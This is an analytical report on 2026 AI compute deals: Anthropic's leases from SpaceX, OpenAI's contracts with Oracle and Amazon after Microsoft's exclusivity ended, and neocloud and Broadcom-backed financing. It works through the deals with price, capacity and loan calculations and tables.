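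Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to serve subscribers, but its researchers could benefit too, because every request handled there frees capacity on Anthropic's other chips.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Tom's Hardware cites Amodei's estimate that about half of the AI industry's spending on compute goes to inference. In April Anthropic was using Amazon chips worth about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them served customers, researchers had the other 335,000. Colossus 1 is worth about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If it took over that much customer work from the Amazon chips, researchers could have had 585,000 H100-equivalents, about 75% more, even if they ran no experiments on Colossus 1 itself.

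The actual gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic raised its usage limits at the same time and customers will have used some of the new capacity. If customers took half, the researchers' share would have grown by 37%. If they took all, research gained no chips, though without the new capacity Anthropic might have had to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers to serve them.

This kind of swap only helps with work that fits on the freed chips, such as separate experiments, because Anthropic still can't combine its Amazon chips with Colossus for one giant training run.

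### June 2026: a short lease and a second tenant

SpaceX said in its May filing that either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk described the deal differently on May 28, as a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

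The final prospectus of June 12 helps reconcile the two descriptions. Neither company could give notice in the first three months, but after that either could leave with 90 days' notice. The two periods total about 180 days, so either company could have been out of the deal by early November 2026. Reuters understood Musk to mean that the 90 days would start only after the 180-day lease, which would have kept both companies in the deal until about February 2027. Anthropic would owe all the payments through May 2029 only if neither company ended the lease early. On June 1 Musk said that the lease might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

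The short term also helped SpaceX with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On May 29 the commission's staff asked whether SpaceX should publish its Anthropic contracts, which it would have to do if its business depended substantially on them. SpaceX replied on June 1 that its business did not, arguing that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models if Anthropic left.

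SpaceX had a motive to make redeployment sound easy, because that argument let it keep the contracts private. But within days it had some evidence for the claim. On June 5 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). The fees would total about US$30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

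Google's fee works out to about $11.46 per chip-hour, more than twice the average in Anthropic's June lease. The most likely explanation is that Google is renting newer chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later reported that SpaceX charges large customers, including Google, roughly $10 to $12 an hour per Blackwell chip.

Google could have ended the contract after a one-month grace period if SpaceX had not provided the chips by September 30. From 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to Anthropic, but a spokesperson for its cloud unit said the SpaceX deal would help it meet demand. This suggests that at least part of the capacity will serve Google's cloud customers. That part would not add to the compute that Google DeepMind can use.

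### October 2026: a larger lease with a later exit

Anthropic and SpaceX kept changing their agreements over the summer. At the end of September, Reuters reported that Anthropic's IPO documents gave a maximum payment to SpaceX of $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The filing Anthropic published on October 26 gave a maximum of $120.5 billion. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The amended filing of November 10 has the same terms, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

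| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee after full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Nvidia chips | about 325,000 | not stated | about 110,000 |
| Planned end | May 2029 | during 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 | January 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and late May 2027 | about April 2027 |

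Anthropic has two earliest exit dates under the October terms because each applies to a separate agreement. The exit dates follow Cape Fear Advisors' reading that a company cannot give notice until the initial period ends.

The earliest date for giving notice therefore became at least five months later, but Anthropic's guarantee did not get much longer. In May, Anthropic had about six months of guaranteed use. On October 26, when it published the new terms, it had a little over five months under one agreement and about seven under the other. SpaceX gave up the chance to reclaim the chips for Grok during the winter in return for Anthropic agreeing to stay.

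The short guarantee also makes the $120.5 billion a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay. If one side gave notice on the earliest possible dates, Anthropic would pay at most $18.6 billion from December through May, which is six months at the full rate.

In the third quarter, a single customer, which SpaceX called "Customer B", provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that the customer was Anthropic. At the June rate, Anthropic would have owed only $3.75 billion for the quarter, so it was probably already using much of the extra capacity. Anthropic said it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter, almost the same amount, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of the expensive compute that pushed Anthropic into a loss.

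The number of chips the October terms added is uncertain. At $10 to $12 per chip per hour, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent 210,000 to 255,000 Blackwell chips. That would bring Anthropic's total to about 550,000 chips and the combined total for Anthropic and Google to about 660,000.

SpaceX probably had about 780,000 AI chips running in September. It planned to add 660,000 by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). If all the new chips arrived on time, SpaceX could supply both tenants in full and keep more than half of its chips for Grok and other customers, but if none did, supplying both tenants in full would leave it only about 120,000. Under the October terms, the Grok team therefore depends on new construction for most of its compute.

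SpaceX has also come to depend on the lease financially. Customer B's share of revenue rose from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third. The only other customer above 10%, which may be several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6%. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic's full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter would make up about half of total revenue, or a little over 40% once Google also pays its full fee. These figures are hard to reconcile with SpaceX's statement in June that its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic.

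### November 2026: returned chips and talk of renewal

In early November, Anthropic executives told financial analysts that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the compute back but that the opposite was more likely. A few days later, he claimed that Anthropic had said it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more.

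Both sides had financial reasons for what they said. Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who had just seen how much its short-term compute cost, and saying it might leave could help it negotiate a lower rent. Musk was defending the income of a company that had recently listed its shares. The filed terms are consistent with the executives' date, because notice given in March would end the later agreement by about June.

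In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 has about that many H200s, so Anthropic may be giving up all the H200s there. If "early 2027" means before April, the companies must have agreed on a separate end date for this cluster, because the general terms allow no exit until then.

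At $5 an hour each, the H200s would bring in about $183 million a month, or 6% of Anthropic's full fee. Anthropic could give them up and still rent more from SpaceX overall by taking newer chips. In that case, the executives and Musk would both be partly right.

The offer also tests SpaceX's claim that it could easily find other customers. The asking price was about 23% below the market rent for an H200, which had itself fallen 16% since November 11. SpaceX had also cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to $10–$12. These prices suggest that SpaceX does not have customers waiting for every chip. Even so, $5 is probably at least what Anthropic paid for the older chips in June. If SpaceX found a tenant at that price, it could replace this part of the lease without losing income, but replacing a customer that pays $3.1 billion a month would be much harder.

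On November 28 Musk said that Google also wanted to rent more computing power. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) mentions both this remark and Google's right to leave its lease from 2027.

SpaceX itself is making much longer commitments than Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that on December 1 SpaceX agreed to lease up to that amount of AI chips and related equipment from a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch in advance and then one-nineteenth of the remaining 85% every quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%. At that pace the payments take almost five years, while Anthropic and Google can both give three months' notice of termination from early 2027.

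## OpenAI's move from Microsoft to Oracle and Amazon

Anthropic could move into SpaceX's data center within weeks because none of its other contracts prevented it. Until January 2025, however, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so a company with spare chips could not rent them to OpenAI at any price without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft then gave up its control in stages, and OpenAI has since signed contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle and $138 billion with Amazon.

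### How Microsoft's rights narrowed

An exclusivity clause limits a lab to the computing capacity that one supplier has or is willing to build. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order before giving it to anyone else. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. On the same day, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States. GeekWire reported that the new terms cleared the way for Stargate.

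A right of first refusal can still slow a lab down. Some competing suppliers won't bid, because they would have to find a site, work out a price and line up lenders, and might then lose the order to the holder of the right. But the right has little effect when its holder doesn't want the order. By October 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) described this as far more than Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet.

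In late October 2025, the two companies ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's future orders. OpenAI says that in the same agreement it contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That order adds to OpenAI's compute but also commits money that OpenAI might have spent at a cheaper cloud.

In January 2025 Microsoft also kept its exclusivity on OpenAI's API, the service through which developers build the models into their own software. OpenAI could train a model on another company's chips but could not use them to sell the API through another cloud. Microsoft has since announced a further amendment that lets OpenAI serve all its products to customers on any cloud.

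| Date | Microsoft's right | What OpenAI could do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Exclusive supplier of cloud capacity | Nothing without Microsoft's consent |
| January 21, 2025 | First refusal on new capacity | Build for research and training, and buy what Microsoft declined to supply |
| Late October 2025 | No first refusal | Buy capacity from anyone |
| Latest amendment | "Primary cloud partner", with products shipping first on Azure | Also serve every product from any cloud |

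Microsoft does not quantify "primary" in its announcement. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to provide the necessary capabilities. This rule could delay a launch on other clouds, but it doesn't affect what OpenAI's researchers do with rented chips.

### The price of the Oracle contract

Oracle became the largest of OpenAI's new suppliers. Scott (2026) puts the contract at $300 billion over five years, and payments are due to begin in 2027. The contract covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity across several sites. Particle.news' *Oracle Reaffirms 4.5GW AI Build as Abilene Expansion Lease Falls Through* reported in March 2026 that Oracle considered this commitment intact.

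Dividing the average yearly payment by the capacity gives a price of about $13 million per megawatt-year. This estimate depends on what the 4.5 gigawatts measures and how soon Oracle delivers the capacity.

| Assumption | Calculation | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| All 4.5 GW runs for all five years | $60 billion ÷ 4,500 MW | $13.3 million |
| The 4.5 GW is facility power, which is 1.3 times IT power | $60 billion ÷ 3,460 MW | $17.3 million of IT power |
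| Capacity also builds up evenly over the first two years | $60 billion ÷ 2,770 MW | $21.7 million of IT power |

All three lines assume that the $300 billion pays only for the 4.5 gigawatts, and that it covers chips, buildings and electricity. The figure in the first line is almost certainly too low, because Oracle can't open every site on the same day. Even so, it is about seven times the $1.9 million per megawatt-year that CoreWeave pays for hosting alone at Ellendale. Most of the price therefore goes to the chips, the power they draw and Oracle's margin.

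At Abilene's ratio of about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, the second and third lines come to roughly $1.60 and $2.00 per H100-equivalent-hour. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $3.34 in June 2026. OpenAI pays about half to three-fifths of that price because it committed for five years and agreed to wait for construction. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, so the real discount is probably larger.

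OpenAI still has to find the money to pay Oracle. The payments average $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion in the fall of 2026, according to Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*.

### Abilene from announcement to running chips

Abilene is the flagship Stargate site, and its eight buildings were designed for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2026, about fourteen months after the Stargate announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that two buildings were training and running models on Nvidia GB200 chips. Oracle was aiming to complete the other six by mid-2026.

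Oracle had handed over six buildings with 618 megawatts, 75% of the total, by its September earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Since 618 megawatts is 75% of 824, Oracle was evidently counting IT power, as Epoch AI does. The table assumes the buildings are equal in size.

| Date | Buildings handed over | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2 of 8 | about 206 MW |
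| September 2026 | 6 of 8 | 618 MW |
| On completion | 8 of 8 | 824 MW |

The chip deliveries suggest that Oracle handed over working computers, not just finished buildings. It delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June through August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, which implies about 69,000 for the spring. The first two buildings have room for up to 100,000. Adding that capacity to the deliveries from both periods gives 300,000 chips, which is also the capacity of six buildings at 50,000 each.

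On November 20, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete". Epoch AI's estimate for November 1 was 824 megawatts, the capacity of the whole campus, so it was probably a few weeks early. The last buildings missed the mid-2026 target by at least four months.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model that it had released by September 2026, at Abilene before all eight buildings there were ready. Renting can evidently provide the concentrated compute needed to train a frontier model.

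### Microsoft takes the Abilene expansion

From mid-2025, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe discussed expanding the campus from about 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0, according to Tom's Hardware. They never finalized the lease. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the talks had collapsed over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped arrange Meta's discussions with Crusoe.

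Microsoft, once the only company allowed to supply OpenAI with cloud capacity, picked up capacity in Texas that OpenAI had turned down. On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would construct two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant there for Microsoft, next to the OpenAI campus, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026).

OpenAI said it preferred other locations, but press accounts give additional reasons. Particle.news lists strained funding, a liquid cooling failure in winter, a wait of about a year for power and a preference for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The preference for Rubin can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft is expected to install Rubin chips at the same site. The wait for power is more convincing, since OpenAI had more than half a dozen other sites under development and may have expected some to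 be ready sooner.

Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) found that no computing capacity was running at the expansion in July 2026. It projects 336 megawatts of IT power in September 2027 and 672 megawatts that November. With Rubin chips, the expansion's two buildings would hold about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, 45% more than the eight buildings next door.

Microsoft reached its agreement with Crusoe about three weeks after the report that the talks had failed. The chips will take another eighteen months or more. A new tenant can therefore quickly take over a site that has no signed lease, but it gets no compute until the site is built.

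OpenAI will also have a smaller share of the country's compute than it would have had with the expansion site, unless it finds as much compute elsewhere. Epoch AI considers Microsoft the likely user of the site. Microsoft could still rent some of the chips to OpenAI under their $250 billion Azure contract, and its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI would give it another reason to do so.

### Amazon as a test of existing chips

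Oracle had to wait for new buildings before it could supply most of OpenAI's capacity. Amazon already ran a large cloud, so its deal with OpenAI gives a better idea of how fast a supplier can deliver from existing data centers.

OpenAI and Amazon announced their $38 billion agreement on November 3, 2025, less than a week after OpenAI had changed its terms with Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Companies rarely negotiate a contract of that size in a few days, so Microsoft's right of first refusal may have been one of the last obstacles. But Microsoft could have declined the order under the old terms, so the timing doesn't prove that its right had delayed the deal.

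OpenAI said it would start using Amazon's machines immediately. The companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026, almost fourteen months after signing. According to Parameter, the deal covers hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, including GB200s and GB300s, and starts in Amazon's existing US data centers.

Amazon could supply some chips at once but needed more than a year to provide the full amount. A cloud company has little reason to keep hundreds of thousands of new chips idle in case a large customer appears. Most of its running chips already serve other customers, and taking them back could break those customers' contracts. Large blocks of underused chips, like Colossus 1, are rare.

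OpenAI and Amazon expanded their agreement in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, which Tom's Hardware reports will be split between Trainium3 and Trainium4. Amazon doesn't plan to start delivering Trainium4 until 2027, so part of that capacity could not have existed when the companies signed.

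If the $100 billion pays for only those 2 gigawatts for all eight years, the price is $6.25 million per megawatt-year, less than half of Oracle's price on the simplest assumption. The gap is smaller per unit of computing power, because a megawatt of Trainium2 provides only about 60% as much as a megawatt at Abilene, though later Trainium chips should do better. The real price would also be higher if some of the capacity arrives late in the eight years.

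OpenAI can't use all of this computing power for research. It has assigned the Trainium capacity to "advanced workloads" that include Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and a new service that runs its models for Amazon's cloud customers. After Microsoft's exclusivity over its compute ended, OpenAI also made Amazon the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier.

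Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but only $15 billion upfront. The other $35 billion depends on conditions that, according to The Information's sources, may require OpenAI to go public or reach a milestone in developing "AGI" (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The full investment would cover about 36% of the $138 billion OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon, and the upfront part covers about 11%.

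### What Oracle's backlog measures

Oracle (2026) reported on September 10 that its contract backlog, which can grow without Oracle installing any chips, had reached $664 billion, up $209 billion in a year.

If a customer signs a five-year contract for 100 megawatts at $13.3 million per megawatt-year, Oracle's backlog rises by about $6.7 billion that day, before the building exists. When the building opens two years later, the contract's backlog is still $6.7 billion. After four years of service it has fallen to $1.3 billion, though the same 100 megawatts is still running. Backlog therefore rises when a customer orders compute for later and falls as the customer uses it.

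Mark reports that Oracle expects only 13% of the $664 billion, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year. Deliveries are a better guide to what customers can use. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts with more than 300,000 chips in the quarter ending in August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. At that pace, Oracle would need about sixteen months to deliver 4.5 gigawatts to OpenAI, even if OpenAI got every new megawatt.

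Some of the backlog also depends on events outside Oracle's control. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data center a force majeure notice because of energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when outside events prevent it from meeting them. Progress has been better at Shackelford in Texas, Oracle's next gigawatt-scale campus. It had all its permits by November 20, and Oracle expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin machines in the following weeks.

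Oracle also has little spare capacity among the chips it already runs. It reported 97.9% utilization in the same quarter, which presumably means that customers were renting nearly all of the chips, whether or not they kept them busy. When contracts came up for renewal, existing customers or their replacements paid 20% more, mostly for chips at least four years old. A lab that suddenly wanted much more compute from Oracle would have to wait for new sites or persuade another customer to give up capacity.

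### When customers prepay or bring their own chips

Oracle has to spend a great deal before OpenAI starts paying. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for a gigawatt of IT power costs $30 billion. At that price, the hardware for the OpenAI contract would cost roughly $104 billion, or $135 billion if all 4.5 gigawatts is IT power.

In newer contracts, Oracle has shifted much of this burden to its customers. Oracle (2026) told investors in March that in most of its recent large AI deals, customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle.

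| Arrangement | Who pays for the chips at first | Who owns the chips | Who can reuse them when the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | Oracle and its lenders | Oracle | Oracle |
| Prepayment | The customer, by paying rent early | Oracle | Oracle |
| Customer's own chips | The customer | The customer | The customer |

A prepayment is in effect a loan from the customer, which Oracle repays in computing services. The customer risks having paid for a site that opens late. A customer that brings its own chips risks their losing value as newer chips come out, but unlike a customer renting Oracle's chips, it can move them to another data center when the contract ends.

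From March through May 2026, Oracle signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts, most of it prepaid or based on customers' own hardware, according to ERP Today's *Oracle’s Q4 2026 Earnings Call*. In the following quarter, Oracle received $11.4 billion of such prepayments, equal to about 40% of its $28.5 billion in capital spending (Oracle, 2026). Oracle does not name the customers who prepaid, so they may or may not include OpenAI.

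These arrangements favor labs that can raise a lot of cash quickly. They could speed up pooling, since Oracle can accept a large order without first borrowing the full cost of the chips. They also make dollar figures harder to compare, because a customer that supplies its own chips should pay much less rent per megawatt. CRN's *5 Things To Watch Amid Underwhelming Oracle Quarter, Massive AI Buildout* reported a related concern from Morgan Stanley that if Oracle does not resell the chips, investors can be less confident that its backlog will turn into the revenue they expect.

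### Oracle's reliance on OpenAI

Bank of America estimated in mid-2026 that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's backlog, then $638 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Oracle has not disclosed the share. The $300 billion contract alone would be 47% of that total, so the estimate is plausible if OpenAI has signed other contracts with Oracle.

Investors have worried about this since at least February 2026. Oracle's shares first rose that month on a plan to raise $50 billion for AI infrastructure. They closed lower after the company said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). In June they fell about 10% in after-hours trading when Oracle announced plans to raise more money. By the end of August, Oracle owed about $125 billion in notes and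 other borrowings.

After another $20 billion sale of debt and shares in November, Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. According to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, Oracle published the statement a minute after the stock market closed and dismissed in advance any report to the contrary. The statement covers Oracle's ability to pay for building the data centers, but not OpenAI's ability to pay the rent.

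If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find other tenants. Its executives claim that they can reassign capacity between customers within hours, and the 20% premium on renewals suggests that demand was strong in the summer. But those renewals involved mostly older chips, and Oracle would have to fill several gigawatts of new ones. Goldman Sachs has warned that data center occupancy will peak in late 2026, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. If Goldman is right, Oracle would be offering that capacity in a weakening market.

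Oracle doesn't expect its operations to bring in more cash than it invests before December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 fiscal year begins. On that forecast, it will still be spending more than it takes in for most of the first year of OpenAI's payments. A missed payment would hurt Oracle most in that year, so it has a strong reason to renegotiate with OpenAI before giving the chips to another lab.

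## CoreWeave, Nscale and other cloud firms that borrow against AI company contracts

Oracle, which is building for OpenAI, can show lenders a large, older software business, but neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nscale have little to show except their customers' contracts. They borrow against an AI lab's promise to pay rent, buy chips with the money, and repay the loan with the rent. A lab can therefore get compute built with other people's money, as long as lenders trust both the lab and the neocloud.

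### How CoreWeave turns a contract into compute

CoreWeave began with one dominant customer, Microsoft, which provided nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2024, according to *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025). In March 2025, less than two months after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI, CoreWeave announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion over five years. The deal also gave OpenAI a stake in CoreWeave. OpenAI added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, for a total of up to $22.4 billion.

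A contract like these becomes compute in roughly six steps:

1. The lab commits to several years of payments. The chips don't have to exist yet.
2. The neocloud borrows, and pledges the contract and the future chips to its lenders.
3. It buys the chips, usually from Nvidia.
4. It leases a building that already has power, or soon will, as CoreWeave did at Ellendale.
5. It installs the chips and hands them over, and the lab starts to pay.
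6. The rent covers electricity and the building first, then interest, then the loan itself.

The fourth step often causes trouble because a neocloud can't do much when its landlord is late. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year after a developer fell behind on a data center. During such a delay, the neocloud earns no rent but still owes interest on any chips it has already bought.

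CoreWeave has grown very quickly by borrowing against its contracts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). But net interest cost it $846 million, or 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, and it lost $709 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*). It planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times the revenue it expected for the year. Its contract backlog had roughly doubled since the end of 2025, to $132.5 billion. OpenAI's three contracts would make up only 17% of that even if CoreWeave had delivered nothing under them yet, so it has clearly found other large customers.

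Some of those customers now provide part of the financing themselves by paying in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in advance payments in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expected prepayments of $9 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). As at Oracle, this helps labs that can raise cash themselves, but a lab without cash still needs a neocloud that can borrow.

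### Anthropic's contracts with Nscale, Volta and Lambda

In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly signed three contracts, worth about $90 billion together, with younger cloud companies.

The largest contract is with Nscale, a two-year-old London company. Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity at a campus in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first of three buildings will hold Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which will start to come online in late 2027. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew during the summer. Google also considered the capacity but declined it after reviewing its investment plans, according to TechFeed.

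Nscale has signed far more business than it has delivered. The Anthropic contract helped double its backlog in four weeks, from $51 billion to about $103 billion. Its 2025 revenue was about $33 million.

Planning documents put the cost of the full 1.35-gigawatt campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. That is about $53 billion per gigawatt, close to the upper estimate of $50 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Information. The table uses these figures to estimate whether Anthropic's rent could repay a loan for its share of the campus. It assumes that Nscale keeps about 75% of its revenue as adjusted profit, as in an illustration Nscale has shown investors. The 8.5% interest rate is what lenders charged for the riskiest debt in another Anthropic deal in 2026.

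| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $45 billion ÷ 6 | $7.5 billion a year |
| Cost of Anthropic's share | $71 billion × 460 ÷ 1,350 | about $24.2 billion |
| Left after running costs | $7.5 billion × 75% | about $5.6 billion a year |
| Loan payments at 8.5% | $24.2 billion repaid over six years | about $5.3 billion a year |
| Loan payments at 12% | $24.2 billion repaid over six years | about $5.9 billion a year |

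The contract just about pays for the chips and the building if Nscale borrows at 8.5%, but not at 12%. A year's delay would have a similar effect, because if Nscale borrowed the full sum a year before the rent began, its payments at 8.5% would rise to about $5.8 billion. Nscale's real position should be somewhat better, since the building and the power plant will outlast the contract and lenders may accept slower repayment for them. Even so, whether such a project makes sense depends largely on the interest rate.

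Nscale would also have to borrow more than the $14.6 billion at which investors valued the company earlier in the year, according to Kobie (2026). It was seeking up to $3.5 billion from Nvidia, the investment firm Third Point and others before listing its shares. That would pay for about 15% of Anthropic's part of the campus.

Price gives Anthropic a good reason to accept a supplier like this. If Nscale gets as much computing power from a megawatt as Epoch AI projects for the Rubin chips at the Abilene expansion, the rent comes to between $0.85 and $1.10 per H100-equivalent-hour, depending on whether the 460 megawatts includes cooling. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $3.34 in June 2026. Computing power will probably be cheaper by late 2027 anyway, so the comparison favors Nscale, but the gap is wide.

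Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, another cloud startup, about a week after Volta launched, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Forkast describes Volta as seven months old, so it had presumably worked in private before the launch. A company that new has no record for a lender to examine. J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if its client doesn't. That equals 13% of the contract, so most of the risk remains with the other parties.

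Anthropic's contract with Lambda is worth about $35 billion. The developer Hut 8 is building the site in Nueces County, Texas, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda*. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* reports that Nvidia has invested in Lambda, supplies the chips and holds the lease on the building. Nvidia can probably borrow and sign leases far more easily than Lambda can. In return for taking the lease, it sells more chips and gains some control over who uses the building.

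### Anthropic Direct and Broadcom's financing

A neocloud normally supplies the building, the chips and the staff to run them together. Under its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic instead secures dedicated buildings and power early and leases the chips separately. It told investors that it can then put off choosing chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Securing the building first makes sense because a powered building takes much longer to get than chips, and a lab that waits to choose its chips can get a newer generation. Anthropic plans to use the program to replace its expensive short-term compute.

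The buildout that Epoch AI traced in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) fits this description. It has one set of loans for the chips and another for the buildings.

For the chips, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic stops paying early on, the lenders will have lent only about as much as the delivered machines cost.

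Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees most of this debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
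| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% is the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to lenders, and part of that gap compensates lenders for being repaid last. The $4.5 billion shows that some investors will lend against Anthropic's promise and the machines alone, but it is only 13% of the total.

The loans for the buildings work similarly. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. They will rent the buildings to Fluidstack, a neocloud that rents them to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer, TeraWulf, has also promised to fund the completion of its buildings. Even with Google's backing and TeraWulf's promise, lenders there charge 7.75%.

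Several developers can build at once, each using a power connection and permits it already holds, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for one company to find and develop every site.

Broadcom also finances rent directly. An Anthropic subsidiary owes it quarterly fees for leased equipment, and under a March 2026 agreement Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of these fees with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found in the published contract that Broadcom accepts the notes in place of rent and never pays cash for them.

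This relief is expensive because the notes carry 9% interest, more than even the riskiest part of the TPU loan, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract carry 13%, which would bring the debt to about $1.47 billion. In exchange, Anthropic can use chips now and pay for them out of revenue it hopes to have later. Broadcom sells more chips but will lose more if Anthropic doesn't earn that revenue.

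### Commitments that depend on a lender or a landlord

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in obligations on November 2. About $213.8 billion of that, or 24%, is under contracts that a party can still end or that start only after some condition is met. The slightly higher total of November 10 barely changes this share if the $213.8 billion stayed the same.

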